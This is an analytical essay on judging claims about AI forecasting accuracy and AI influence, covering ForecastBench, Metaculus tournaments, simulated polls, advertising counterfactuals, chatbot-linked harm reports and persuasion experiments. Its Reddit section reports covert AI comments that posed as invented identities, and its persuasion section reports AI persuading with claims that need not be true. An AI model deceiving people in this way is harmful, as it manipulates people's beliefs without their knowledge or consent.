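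A small test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two forecasters are equal. "Statistically indistinguishable from experts" may just mean the developer asked too few questions. Reporting the difference with a confidence interval is better because readers can then see whether a large gap remains possible.

The 610 questions must also be independent, but real questions rarely are. Ten questions about the same war may all depend on whether a ceasefire holds, and a developer who advertises a thousand forecasts about one election has tested the system on little more than one event. Kevin Murphy's 400 questions yielded 791 forecasts to score because some had several resolution dates. Those forecasts can overlap too, since a share price that is up after a week is more likely to be up after a month. If questions come in groups of five and the differences within a group have a correlation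 of 0.5, the evaluator needs 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as many questions, or about 1,830.

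## Compare the claim with prospective tests of AI forecasting

Several organisations have tested AI forecasters on hundreds of questions. An evaluator can use their results to judge how surprising a claimed AI prediction is, since people who make such claims rarely have 600 scored forecasts to support them. The best evidence comes from *prospective tests*, in which forecasters record their answers before the outcomes exist, so the outcomes can't leak into the forecasts as they can in a backtest.

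These results mostly affect the odds an evaluator starts with. In the earlier example, someone who gave a system a 10% chance of being able to name the right day moved to 44% after one correct prediction announced in advance. Someone who started at 60%, because the system had done well on similar questions in a live tournament, would move to 91% after the same prediction. The questions do have to be similar, because a good record on interest rates is weak evidence that a chatbot can name the day a war will start.

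### ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Each round has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from templates and public data such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are *market questions*, taken from betting and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The organisers consider market questions the better test of human-like skill, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Many market questions concern one-off events, whereas dataset questions reward looking up a lot of numbers.

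The human benchmark is the median of the answers that 39 superforecasters gave to one set of questions on 21 July 2024, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a long analysis posted on a forum. AI systems answer newer questions, so the organisers adjust the scores for difficulty. On a market question, they subtract the Brier score of the market price. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on these and the market 0.100, so their adjusted score was −0.017. An AI system ranks above them on market questions if it beats the market by more than 0.017 on its own set of questions.

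AI systems quickly caught up with superforecasters. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that the best model tested, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, gets forecasts from several models and uses another model to produce the final answer.

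The Forecasting Research Institute reported p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The last figure means that if DeepMind's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 14% of the time. None of the p-values is low enough to establish a difference, but the test could easily have missed one. With 57 questions and the standard deviation of 0.15 assumed earlier, the true difference would have to be about 0.056 for a comparison to have 80% power. That is more than three times the superforecasters' lead over the market. The institute qualified its claim with "likely" and added that the results fit parity better than AI being ahead.

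In the autumn, the overall scores of superforecasters and the best specialised AI systems were still very close. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports scores on the Brier Index, where 100 is perfect: 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people, and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. Most anecdotes are about ordinary chatbots, which by this measure forecast slightly worse than a member of the public. This may change, as *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

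### Good Judgment's objections

*Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, argues that it is unfair to compare systems that keep improving with a single set of human answers from 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in.

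The complaint about age is fair, and the institute lists it first among its own caveats. The complaint about working alone is weaker, because the median of 39 people's forecasts already has much of the advantage of pooling opinions, though not of discussing them. AI entrants also get only one forecast per market question.

The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions and some that ask for a range of values instead of a yes or no. In October, Harford wrote that the institute was still gathering human forecasts, and no results seem to have appeared by early December. Good Judgment expects the new round to be only a temporary fix. It would prefer an ongoing competition in which all participants can update their forecasts and decision makers propose the questions.

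Good Judgment also objects that too many questions are about data. The institute agrees that AI may have an advantage on dataset questions, which is partly why it emphasized that Cassi outranked the superforecasters on market questions. But Good Judgment points out that some market questions are similar to dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. This limits what a good score covers, but it doesn't make the score wrong. A system that matches superforecasters on temperatures and share prices is still useful to people who need those forecasts.

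The last objection comes from superforecasters. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that some of them thought beating it would mean little. One superforecaster warned that if enough systems enter, one of them will eventually pass by luck.

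This is the same problem as counting the attempts behind a lucky guess, and it affects ForecastBench's two halves differently. In July's preliminary results, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions. Several are probably similar (the top three came from one company, Torchcast), but luck is still a poor explanation for so many. On market questions, only two entries from a very large field, Cassi and an anonymous one, ranked above the superforecasters, and luck could explain that.

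Anyone quoting ForecastBench scores should also check their dates. The superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus attributed the fall to the scale, which depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions so far, and the newer ones were harder. The best AI score in April was 75.8, so a reader who compared it with the superforecasters' August score could wrongly conclude that AI was already ahead in April.

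### Copying the market price

On market questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so an entrant can score well by copying that price instead of forecasting. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus worked out what someone would score by submitting the price unchanged:

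| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The organisers' models gained about 16 points from seeing the price, but would have scored higher still by repeating it. These models cannot look up news, so a system with web search should score more than 51.5 without the price. Even so, an advertised score of 70 on these questions is slightly lower than a system would get by copying the price.

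Dominus also compared 527 entrants with the market, and 442 were significantly less accurate. The post says they lost to the price they were shown, but the comparison used the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and slightly more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). Against the price entrants did see, about three quarters of the leaderboard entries (204 of 273) still scored no better than an entrant who had copied it.

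No entrant clearly beat the fresher price once Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017) came closest. Dominus thinks it fair to judge these two without that correction, because other people had named them before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark since 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for ranking high on market questions, presumably on many of the same forecasts. Scoring both on a new batch of questions would test whether either beats the price.

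The superforecasters had the prices too, and one of them wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. A sensible forecaster uses whatever information is available. But if the system saw the price, a client can't tell from its score how it would do on a question that nobody is betting on.

The Financial Times backtested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. By Good Judgment's account, the system only matched the market, and according to its written reasoning for one meeting, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 rate cut, for example, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The company has an obvious interest in this comparison, and the advantage in this example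 is small. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% for an event that happens improves the Brier score by 0.0064.

To judge an after-the-fact claim, the evaluator should find the market price when the system answered. A chatbot that gave an event a 90% chance when traders gave it 88% added almost nothing to the market's forecast, even if the event then happened.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

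FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, avoids several of these problems because people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 edition, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus had picked for their track records, answered 99 of the questions. They could see and discuss each other's forecasts, which were hidden from the bots.

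Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecasts with the combined forecasts of ten bots. It chose the bots by their results on the 198 questions that the professionals did not answer, so a bot couldn't get onto the team by being lucky on the questions used in the comparison.

On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* is the probability that the bot team gave to what happened and *h* is the probability that the professionals gave it. A score of 0 is a tie. At −20, the bots typically gave the right answer 57% where the professionals gave it 70%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the average for every season in which both sides took part:

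| Season | Bots' score | Did the professionals win significantly? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Nearly all the improvement came between mid-2025 and early 2026. The change from spring to summer could easily be noise (p = 0.784). The professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The result is therefore compatible with a true lead of up to around six points for either side, but not with a gap like that of 2025. In July 2026 Good Judgment still cited Metaculus as reporting that professionals led "by a large margin", which is now out of date.

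People still do well as individuals. In the summer, professionals took the top four places in a combined ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Luck affects individual rankings more than the team comparison because so many individuals are ranked.

The ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. A few carefully built systems can match professional forecasters, so an evaluator should ask whether the system in the story is one of them.

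The Metaculus Cup is a looser contest, open to anyone, with about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, Preseen's bot came third, behind two people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, in the summer season, a bot called laertes was leading with 661 points, the best human had 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. The season was still in progress but must have been nearly over, because Metaculus gives 28 August as the start of the autumn Cup.

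De Neufville works with Preseen but is fairly modest about what the Cup proves, comparing its results to exhibition matches. On the same assumptions as before, its fifty questions would reliably separate two forecasters only if their Brier scores differed by about 0.06, and the leaders are probably much closer than that. FutureEval provides better evidence, and its results suggest a near tie.

### Simulated voters

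Aaru and some other companies forecast by adding up the answers of simulated people. Researchers have mostly tested this method on past elections and surveys, which carries the usual risk of leakage.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes a prospective test on 14 competitive US Senate races. For each state, the researchers drew 1,000 imaginary voters from a detailed breakdown of the population, which they had calibrated to the 2024 election. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol then estimated how each of them would vote. The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day:

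| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits commercially from this result. It also built the simulation, and a company that sells simulations might have built a better one. But it finalized the forecasts in advance and documented the method, which is more than most vendors of simulated respondents have done.

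One national error can affect all 14 races, so they are not 14 independent tests. If you remove each method's average lean, the typical errors fall to about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls, which halves the difference. The test is decent evidence against the claim that simulated voters have made polls obsolete, but much weaker evidence about which method would do better in the next election.

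The simulation was less accurate for particular groups. It generally got the direction of demographic divides right but made them too small, and its largest errors were for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. An earlier Verasight study, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), found a similar problem. Its simulated respondents were off by 6.6 points overall, but by 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents.

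The model had pulled every group towards an even split, so errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the total. Silver Bulletin is sceptical of AI polls but accepts that some techniques can reproduce a survey's overall results quickly and cheaply. An accurate total is therefore no reason to believe a vendor's claim to have predicted how a particular group would react.

### Which questions the good results cover

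AI systems have matched top human forecasters on questions about public events that have clear resolution criteria and mostly resolve within weeks or months. Their forecasts of events years away are largely untested because few such questions have resolved. The tests also hardly ever include questions about private individuals, so they offer little support for a claim that a chatbot foresaw what a particular customer or colleague would do.

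Both people and AI systems have a poor record of forecasting AI progress so far. Alexander reports that in early summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one by September. One such surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts he spoke to do not think there is a problem.

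*Conditional questions* are about how likely one thing is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Several companies already sell answers to them. But AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement, and thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions in November 2026. The institute was working on a new test.

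Causal questions are even harder. Suppose a system forecasts that the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The forecast could be accurate simply because voters punish the Republicans for an economy that is already bad and stays bad. In that case, its accuracy would give no reason to think that a Democratic victory harms the economy.

The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to check answers to causal questions. They can't rerun an election, but they can load a saved game, change one thing, and play it again to see what difference it made.

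## Ask what people would have done without the AI system

An evaluator testing an influence claim can't observe what the same people would have done without the chatbot, so the evaluator usually has to estimate this from people who didn't use the chatbot. The estimate is only as good as the match between the two groups.

### Effects and selection

*Y*(1) is what a person does after encountering the system, and *Y*(0) is what the same person would have done without it. The effect on that person is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Only one of the two happens, so evaluators instead estimate an average effect over many people.

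Most anecdotes compare users with non-users instead. That difference mixes two things:

users' average outcome − non-users' average outcome = average effect on users + selection

*Selection* is the gap between what users would have done without the system and what non-users did. If this gap is large, a system that had no effect on behaviour can appear to have had a large one.

Selection can arise because people choose what they use. Most smokers who download a chatbot to help them quit have already decided to quit, so they would succeed at a higher rate than other smokers even if the chatbot did nothing to help.

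Comparing people with their own past avoids this problem, but prior trends can distort the comparison. The colleague who complained to the bus driver may be right that the bus is now more punctual. But it may already have been improving for months before the complaint, since the city opened a bus lane.

The third error is reverse causation, where the supposed effect is the cause. If heavy users of companion chatbots are lonelier than light users, it may be because lonely people look for company.

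Random assignment deals with all three, because a coin toss doesn't depend on who wants to quit smoking or who is lonely. The two groups can still differ by chance, but the difference shrinks as the groups grow.

### How large the error can be

Advertising provides some of the best evidence on what people would have done anyway, because researchers can measure the same campaign with and without a randomised control group. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues did this for 15 Facebook campaigns in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2018). Users in the test group could see the campaign's ads. When a user in the control group was due to see one, Facebook showed the next ad in the queue instead.

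One retailer's campaign involved 25.5 million users. Only 37% of the test group actually saw the ads, and 0.079% of those people bought something online. Among people in the test group who didn't see the ads, 0.025% did. By this comparison the ads more than tripled purchases, an increase of 216%. (The paper prints 316%, which matches the ratio of the two rates, not the increase.)

The control group, whose purchase rate was 0.033%, shows how much of this would have happened anyway. Because Facebook assigned the groups at random, about 37% of the control group were people who would otherwise have seen the ads, and the other 63% should have bought at the 0.025% rate. For the overall rate to be 0.033%, the 37% must have bought at a rate of about 0.046%. The ads therefore raised the purchase rate among those who saw them from 0.046% to 0.079%, a 73% increase. Of the 0.054-percentage-point gap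 between people who saw the ads and people who didn't, 0.033 points came from the ads and 0.021 from selection.

Analysts usually adjust a crude comparison like this for differences between the groups, such as age, location and how often people use Facebook. Gordon and colleagues tried several standard adjustments without using the control groups. For this retailer, the best one gave 74%, which was almost exactly right. For another campaign, the trial found a barely detectable increase of 2.4%, while the closest adjusted estimate was 1,306%. For a third, most of the adjusted estimates showed the ads reducing purchases by 6% to 14%, but the trial again found an increase of 2.4%. In half of the campaigns that measured purchases, the estimates were wrong by more than a factor of three, and an advertiser without a trial could not have known whether its campaign was one of them.

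More data helped less than one might hope. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the exercise on 663 trials, with over 5,000 pieces of information about each user. One method, propensity score matching, compares people who had similar estimated chances of seeing the ads. A newer one, double machine learning, predicts both who sees the ads and who responds, then looks for a relationship between the errors in the two predictions.

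| Outcome | Median increase in the trials | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases, the better method's median estimate was nearly five times too high. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the statistics. Facebook chooses who sees each ad through a rapid auction based partly on who is likely to respond, and it does not keep all the information used in each choice.

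Ignoring what people would have done anyway can be expensive. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes experiments at eBay, which was paying search engines to show its ads. When eBay stopped advertising on searches that included its own name, 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free search results, because those people were already on their way to eBay. The company then switched off its ads for ordinary product searches in a random selection of about 30% of the country's media markets. A simple comparison of spending and sales had suggested a return on investment of over 4,000%, or about 1,600% after controlling for place and date. The estimate from the experiment was −63%, meaning that eBay got back about 37 cents per dollar spent.

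Non-randomised studies don't always fail this badly. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) contrasts advertising with medicine, where a review found that well-designed observational studies did not systematically exaggerate the effects of treatments. But many claims about AI resemble advertising more than medicine. If a company reports that customers who chatted with its AI assistant bought three times as much, it is comparing people interested enough to ask a question with people who were not.

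### Cambridge Analytica

The claims about Cambridge Analytica fail before this question arises, because the firm may have had less data than its group advertised. The group's marketing material claimed more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO, the UK regulator that investigated the firm, reviewed 42 computers, 31 servers and over 300,000 documents, and thought the claim may have been exaggerated. The largest consumer dataset the ICO lists had 3,000 data points on 100 million people. The personality profiles that made the firm famous covered 30 million people, with ten data points each.

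The ICO also reported that the models had some success predicting the characteristics of people whose data was used to train them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Testing the models on people in the training data would therefore probably overstate how well they predict.

Many people believed that the firm had helped swing Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. An evaluator can test this claim without estimating a counterfactual, by checking whether the system ever reached the people it supposedly influenced. The ICO found that the firm was not involved in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries about the membership data of UKIP, a pro-Leave party. The Facebook data an academic had sold the firm covered registered voters in the United States, so the firm could not have used it to target British voters.

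The American case is less clear. The ICO suspected that some of the data had informed advertising in the 2016 presidential election, but couldn't determine which data, if any, went into a particular part of a campaign. It was investigating breaches of data protection law and did not measure anyone's vote. Its letter is good evidence that the firm oversold its methods. It doesn't prove that the adverts had no effect, though people sometimes cite it as proof. That would require comparing voters who saw the adverts with similar voters who did not.

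### The Reddit experiment

The University of Zurich's experiment on r/ChangeMyView produced better data than Cambridge Analytica did. Its covert accounts posted AI-written comments from November 2024 to March 2025. After the moderators revealed the experiment, Reddit let them release an archive of 1,532 of the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses that archive. The Zurich researchers' draft reported that the AI's success rate was three to six times that of humans.

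A sixfold advantage is surprisingly large. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared AI and human persuaders and found almost no difference on average, although results varied a lot between studies. AI has done better in later controlled experiments, but an advantage this large is still a reason to look closely at the comparison.

The human success rate in *Can AI Change Your View?* is how often a direct reply to a post earned a delta, the forum's award for changing someone's view. It includes hasty one-line replies and those that arrived after the discussion had moved on. The AI usually replied about 15 minutes after its assigned post appeared, and only to posts that did not require knowledge of events after 2023.

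The researchers anticipated some of these objections and report that the results held up when they allowed for the timing of comments. They also compared the AI with individual people who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The two best versions of the AI did better than about 98% of these people, so its advantage wasn't just over careless commenters.

A bigger problem is that every post received an AI comment, so there is no record of what the posters would have done without one. Suppose a post attracts 20 direct replies from humans, each with an independent 2.7% chance of earning a delta, the average human rate in the draft. The chance that at least one reply earns a delta is 1 − 0.973²⁰, or about 42%. Many of the people who gave the AI a delta might otherwise have given one to somebody else. To estimate the AI's effect on people's views, the researchers could have left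 a random half of the posts without AI comments and compared how many posters in each half awarded a delta to anyone.

The success rate also depends on which posts are included. The AI commented on 1,061 posts, but the draft excludes those later deleted, which leaves 478. If posters were more likely to delete posts when they disliked the AI's argument, excluding those posts inflates the success rate. The three versions together earned about 70 deltas on the remaining posts, assuming equal group sizes. If none of the deleted posts had led to a delta, the rate over all 1,061 would be 6.6%. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. Both rates are well above 2.7%, but they make the advantage closer to threefold than sixfold.

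A delta is a fairly weak measure of persuasion. People can award one for a partial change of view, and in one of the draft's examples, someone gives one to a commenter for raising factors they had ignored. Nobody checked whether the changes lasted. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) adds that the study had no controls for bots, so some of the posters the AI persuaded may have been AI systems themselves.

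For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies. Another AI model compared them in pairs, in a knockout tournament, and the winner was posted. Picking a winner this way isn't selective reporting, because the choice was made before anyone knew how the poster would react. It is also a realistic test of what a manipulator could do, since extra drafts are easy to generate. But the result reflects the whole system, including the judging model and the researcher who checked each comment for harmful content, so it does not show how persuasive a chatbot's first answer would be.

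The comments also contained lies that most human commenters presumably don't tell. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed used an AI model to classify the comments and found first-person claims to an identity in 42.9% of them. An invented life story may be persuasive whether a person or an AI writes it. To separate the effect of skilled writing from the effect of lying, the researchers would have needed AI comments without false identities, or human commenters who were free to make things up.

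The comparison among the three versions of the AI is more trustworthy, because the researchers did assign posts to these at random. They gave one version guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's past comments. It earned deltas on 18% of posts, against 17% for the version without this information, a difference well within the margin of error. A third version, trained on comments that had previously won deltas, earned them on only 9%. The best evidence in the study therefore suggests that profiling the posters added little.

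The team had preregistered the study, but that doesn't make up for the missing control group. Preregistration also works best when readers can compare the plan with a full paper, and there isn't one. After an outcry over the lack of consent, the researchers decided "of their own accord" not to publish, the university told Research Live. They withdrew over ethics, so the withdrawal is no reason to think the numbers are wrong. But outsiders have only a short draft, and they can't redo the main analysis from the released comments because these aren't labelled by version.

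Covert AI comments probably earn deltas more often than typical human comments, but the experiment doesn't show that the AI changed more minds than would have changed without it.

### Reports of delusion and self-harm

Some of the most serious influence claims are that a chatbot drew someone into a delusion or contributed to a suicide. These reports often come from grieving relatives and deserve careful investigation. But the number of reports cannot show whether chatbots are causing harm, because so many people use chatbots that some would have developed delusions or died by suicide anyway.

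About 9 people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year, according to the World Health Organization. If a billion chatbot users had the same rate, about 90,000 would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. If half of all users open a chatbot on a typical day, about 45,000 of those people would have used one on the day they died. *International incidence of psychotic disorders* (Jongsma et al., 2019) reports about 27 new cases per 100,000 people a year, which would mean about 270,000 new cases a year among a billion users. Chatbot users differ from the world population in age, wealth and health, so these figures are rough.

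Some of those people will have discussed their distress or delusions with a chatbot, as others have with friends, priests and radio hosts. A journalist could therefore find hundreds of harrowing transcripts even if chatbots were harmless.

The same arithmetic also gives a company no grounds for dismissing the reports. If chatbots raised the suicide rate among their users by 1%, there would be 900 more deaths a year, and nobody would notice them in a total of 90,000. If chatbots talked some people out of suicide, the lives saved would be just as hard to see. A company that says the deaths would have happened anyway also needs evidence of what people would have done without the chatbot.

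### When a single case is informative

Doctors who review suspected side effects of drugs have long had to judge individual cases without a control group. A common tool is the questionnaire in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981). A case gains two points if the reaction began after the patient took the drug, one if it improved when the patient stopped, and two if it returned when the patient started again. It loses a point if something else could have caused the reaction, and gains two if the reviewer can rule out other causes. After a few more questions, a total of nine or more makes the drug a "definite" cause, and five to eight a "probable" one.

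*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a case that does well on such criteria. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. For three months he had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide, which he said he did after consulting ChatGPT. Bromide poisoning is known to cause psychosis and is now very rare, so coincidence is a poor explanation. The man recovered in hospital after he stopped taking the bromide, though he also received an antipsychotic.

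There is strong evidence that bromide caused the man's psychosis, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT caused him to take bromide, because the doctors never saw his conversations. When they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. This makes his account plausible, but he might have asked a different question or ignored a warning.

In most reported cases the suspected cause is the conversation, so the complete transcript is the most important evidence. An evaluator should check who first raised the harmful idea. If a man tells a chatbot that he is a prophet and it agrees, it may have strengthened a belief he already held. If the chatbot first suggests it and he then repeats its phrases to his family, he probably got them from the chatbot. The evaluator should also look for places where the chatbot challenged the belief or urged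 the user to get help, which a published excerpt may leave out.

Timing can rule out a claim more easily than it can prove one. A delusion recorded in a diary before the first conversation did not start with the chatbot, although the chatbot may have made it worse. An existing illness doesn't mean the chatbot was harmless, just as a drug that is dangerous only to people with weak hearts is still dangerous. The question is whether the person would have come to the same harm at about the same time without the chatbot.

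Improvement after someone stops using a chatbot is weaker evidence that it caused their illness than improvement after stopping a drug would be. People often stop using the chatbot because they have been admitted to hospital, where they also get medication, sleep and company. Many episodes also fade without treatment. A relapse when the person returns to the chatbot would be stronger evidence, but it would be unethical to arrange one. Even when a relapse happens naturally, the person could have gone back to the chatbot because the illness was already returning.

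### What population studies add

A convincing case can show that a chatbot harmed somebody, but researchers need to study whole populations to find out how often this happens. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that in a given week about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The figures estimate how many people in crisis may be talking to ChatGPT, which is a good reason to make its answers safe, but they don't measure how many would have been in crisis without it.

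Health records provide evidence that doesn't depend on the companies. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them. The true number could be much higher, because staff may not ask about chatbots or write down the answer. It could also be lower, because we can't tell from the notes how these patients would have fared without chatbots.

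Experiments can come closer to answering the causal question. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks, with text or voice and with different topics of conversation. People who spent more time with it reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. But participants chose how much time to spend, so, as in a survey, the loneliness and dependence may have caused the heavier use. The study also had no group without a chatbot. And a trial of a thousand people is far too small to detect a change in the rate of psychosis, since fewer than one of them would be expected to develop it in an average year.

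AI companies are in the best position to gather better evidence. When a company tests a new version of a chatbot on a random share of its users, it could compare how often signs of crisis appear in that group and among users of the old version. With tens of millions of people in each group, even a small difference would show up, but the company still would not know how either version compares with having no chatbot.

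## Compare the claim with controlled experiments on AI persuasion

Researchers have run randomised experiments on AI persuasion with tens of thousands of people. An evaluator can use the results as a baseline for effect size, much as forecasting tournaments provide a baseline for predictions. A company's claim that one chat moved its customers' opinions by ten points is fairly ordinary, but a chatbot that secretly moved a whole electorate by ten points would have had about ten times the effect found in the closest experiment.

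### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants usually come from a website that pays people to take surveys. They rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and software then assigns them at random to a treatment or a control group. An AI system instructed to argue for the policy exchanges messages with each person in the treatment group for several minutes. Afterwards everyone rates the policy again.

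Suppose both groups start at 45, the treatment group ends at 58 and the control group ends at 47. The estimated effect is 11 percentage points, not 13, because the control group moved by 2 without hearing the argument. In the best designs, the control group also talks to an AI system, but about something neutral. This *active control* keeps any effect of simply talking to an AI system out of the estimate.

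Random assignment alone would make the comparison fair. Adjusting for the first rating makes it more precise, because people's final answers depend mostly on what they already thought. If the two ratings have a correlation of *r*, the adjustment removes a fraction *r*² of the variance in the final rating. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, the correlation in the control group was 0.94, so adjusting would remove 88% of the variance in that group. If the correlation were that high in every group, researchers would need only about 12% as many participants for the same precision.

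An average shift of ten points on this scale could mean that everyone moved from 40 to 50, or that one person in ten moved from 0 to 100 while the rest stayed put, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Other experiments report the share of people who support the policy, also in percentage points, so two similar numbers may measure different things.

Controlled experiments measure how a persuasive conversation affects people who have one. They don't measure whether those people would have started the conversation themselves, or what opposing arguments they would have heard afterwards. Participants may also guess what result the researchers hope for and adjust their answers to match.

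### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; November revision of a June paper) reports four preregistered experiments in which persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary participants, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The experts could prepare in advance and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. In the first three experiments, people and AI systems argued by text for one of ten positions on British policy, and participants did not learn whether their partner was a person or an AI.

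The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did, or 6.0 points if the debaters are compared only with the AI in their own experiment. The AI systems also moved opinions 5.9 points further than the canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

In the second experiment, the debaters got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments. The researchers also held some of the AI conversations to roughly the debaters' message length and speed:

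| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The restricted AI only tied with the coached debaters, so most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write in the time available. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without the restrictions and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The claims did not have to be true to persuade, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

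In some anecdotes, a bot posing as a person wins someone over with a few short messages. Such a bot doesn't use the main advantage that AI had in these experiments, so the experiments are poor evidence that it was more persuasive than a skilled human would have been.

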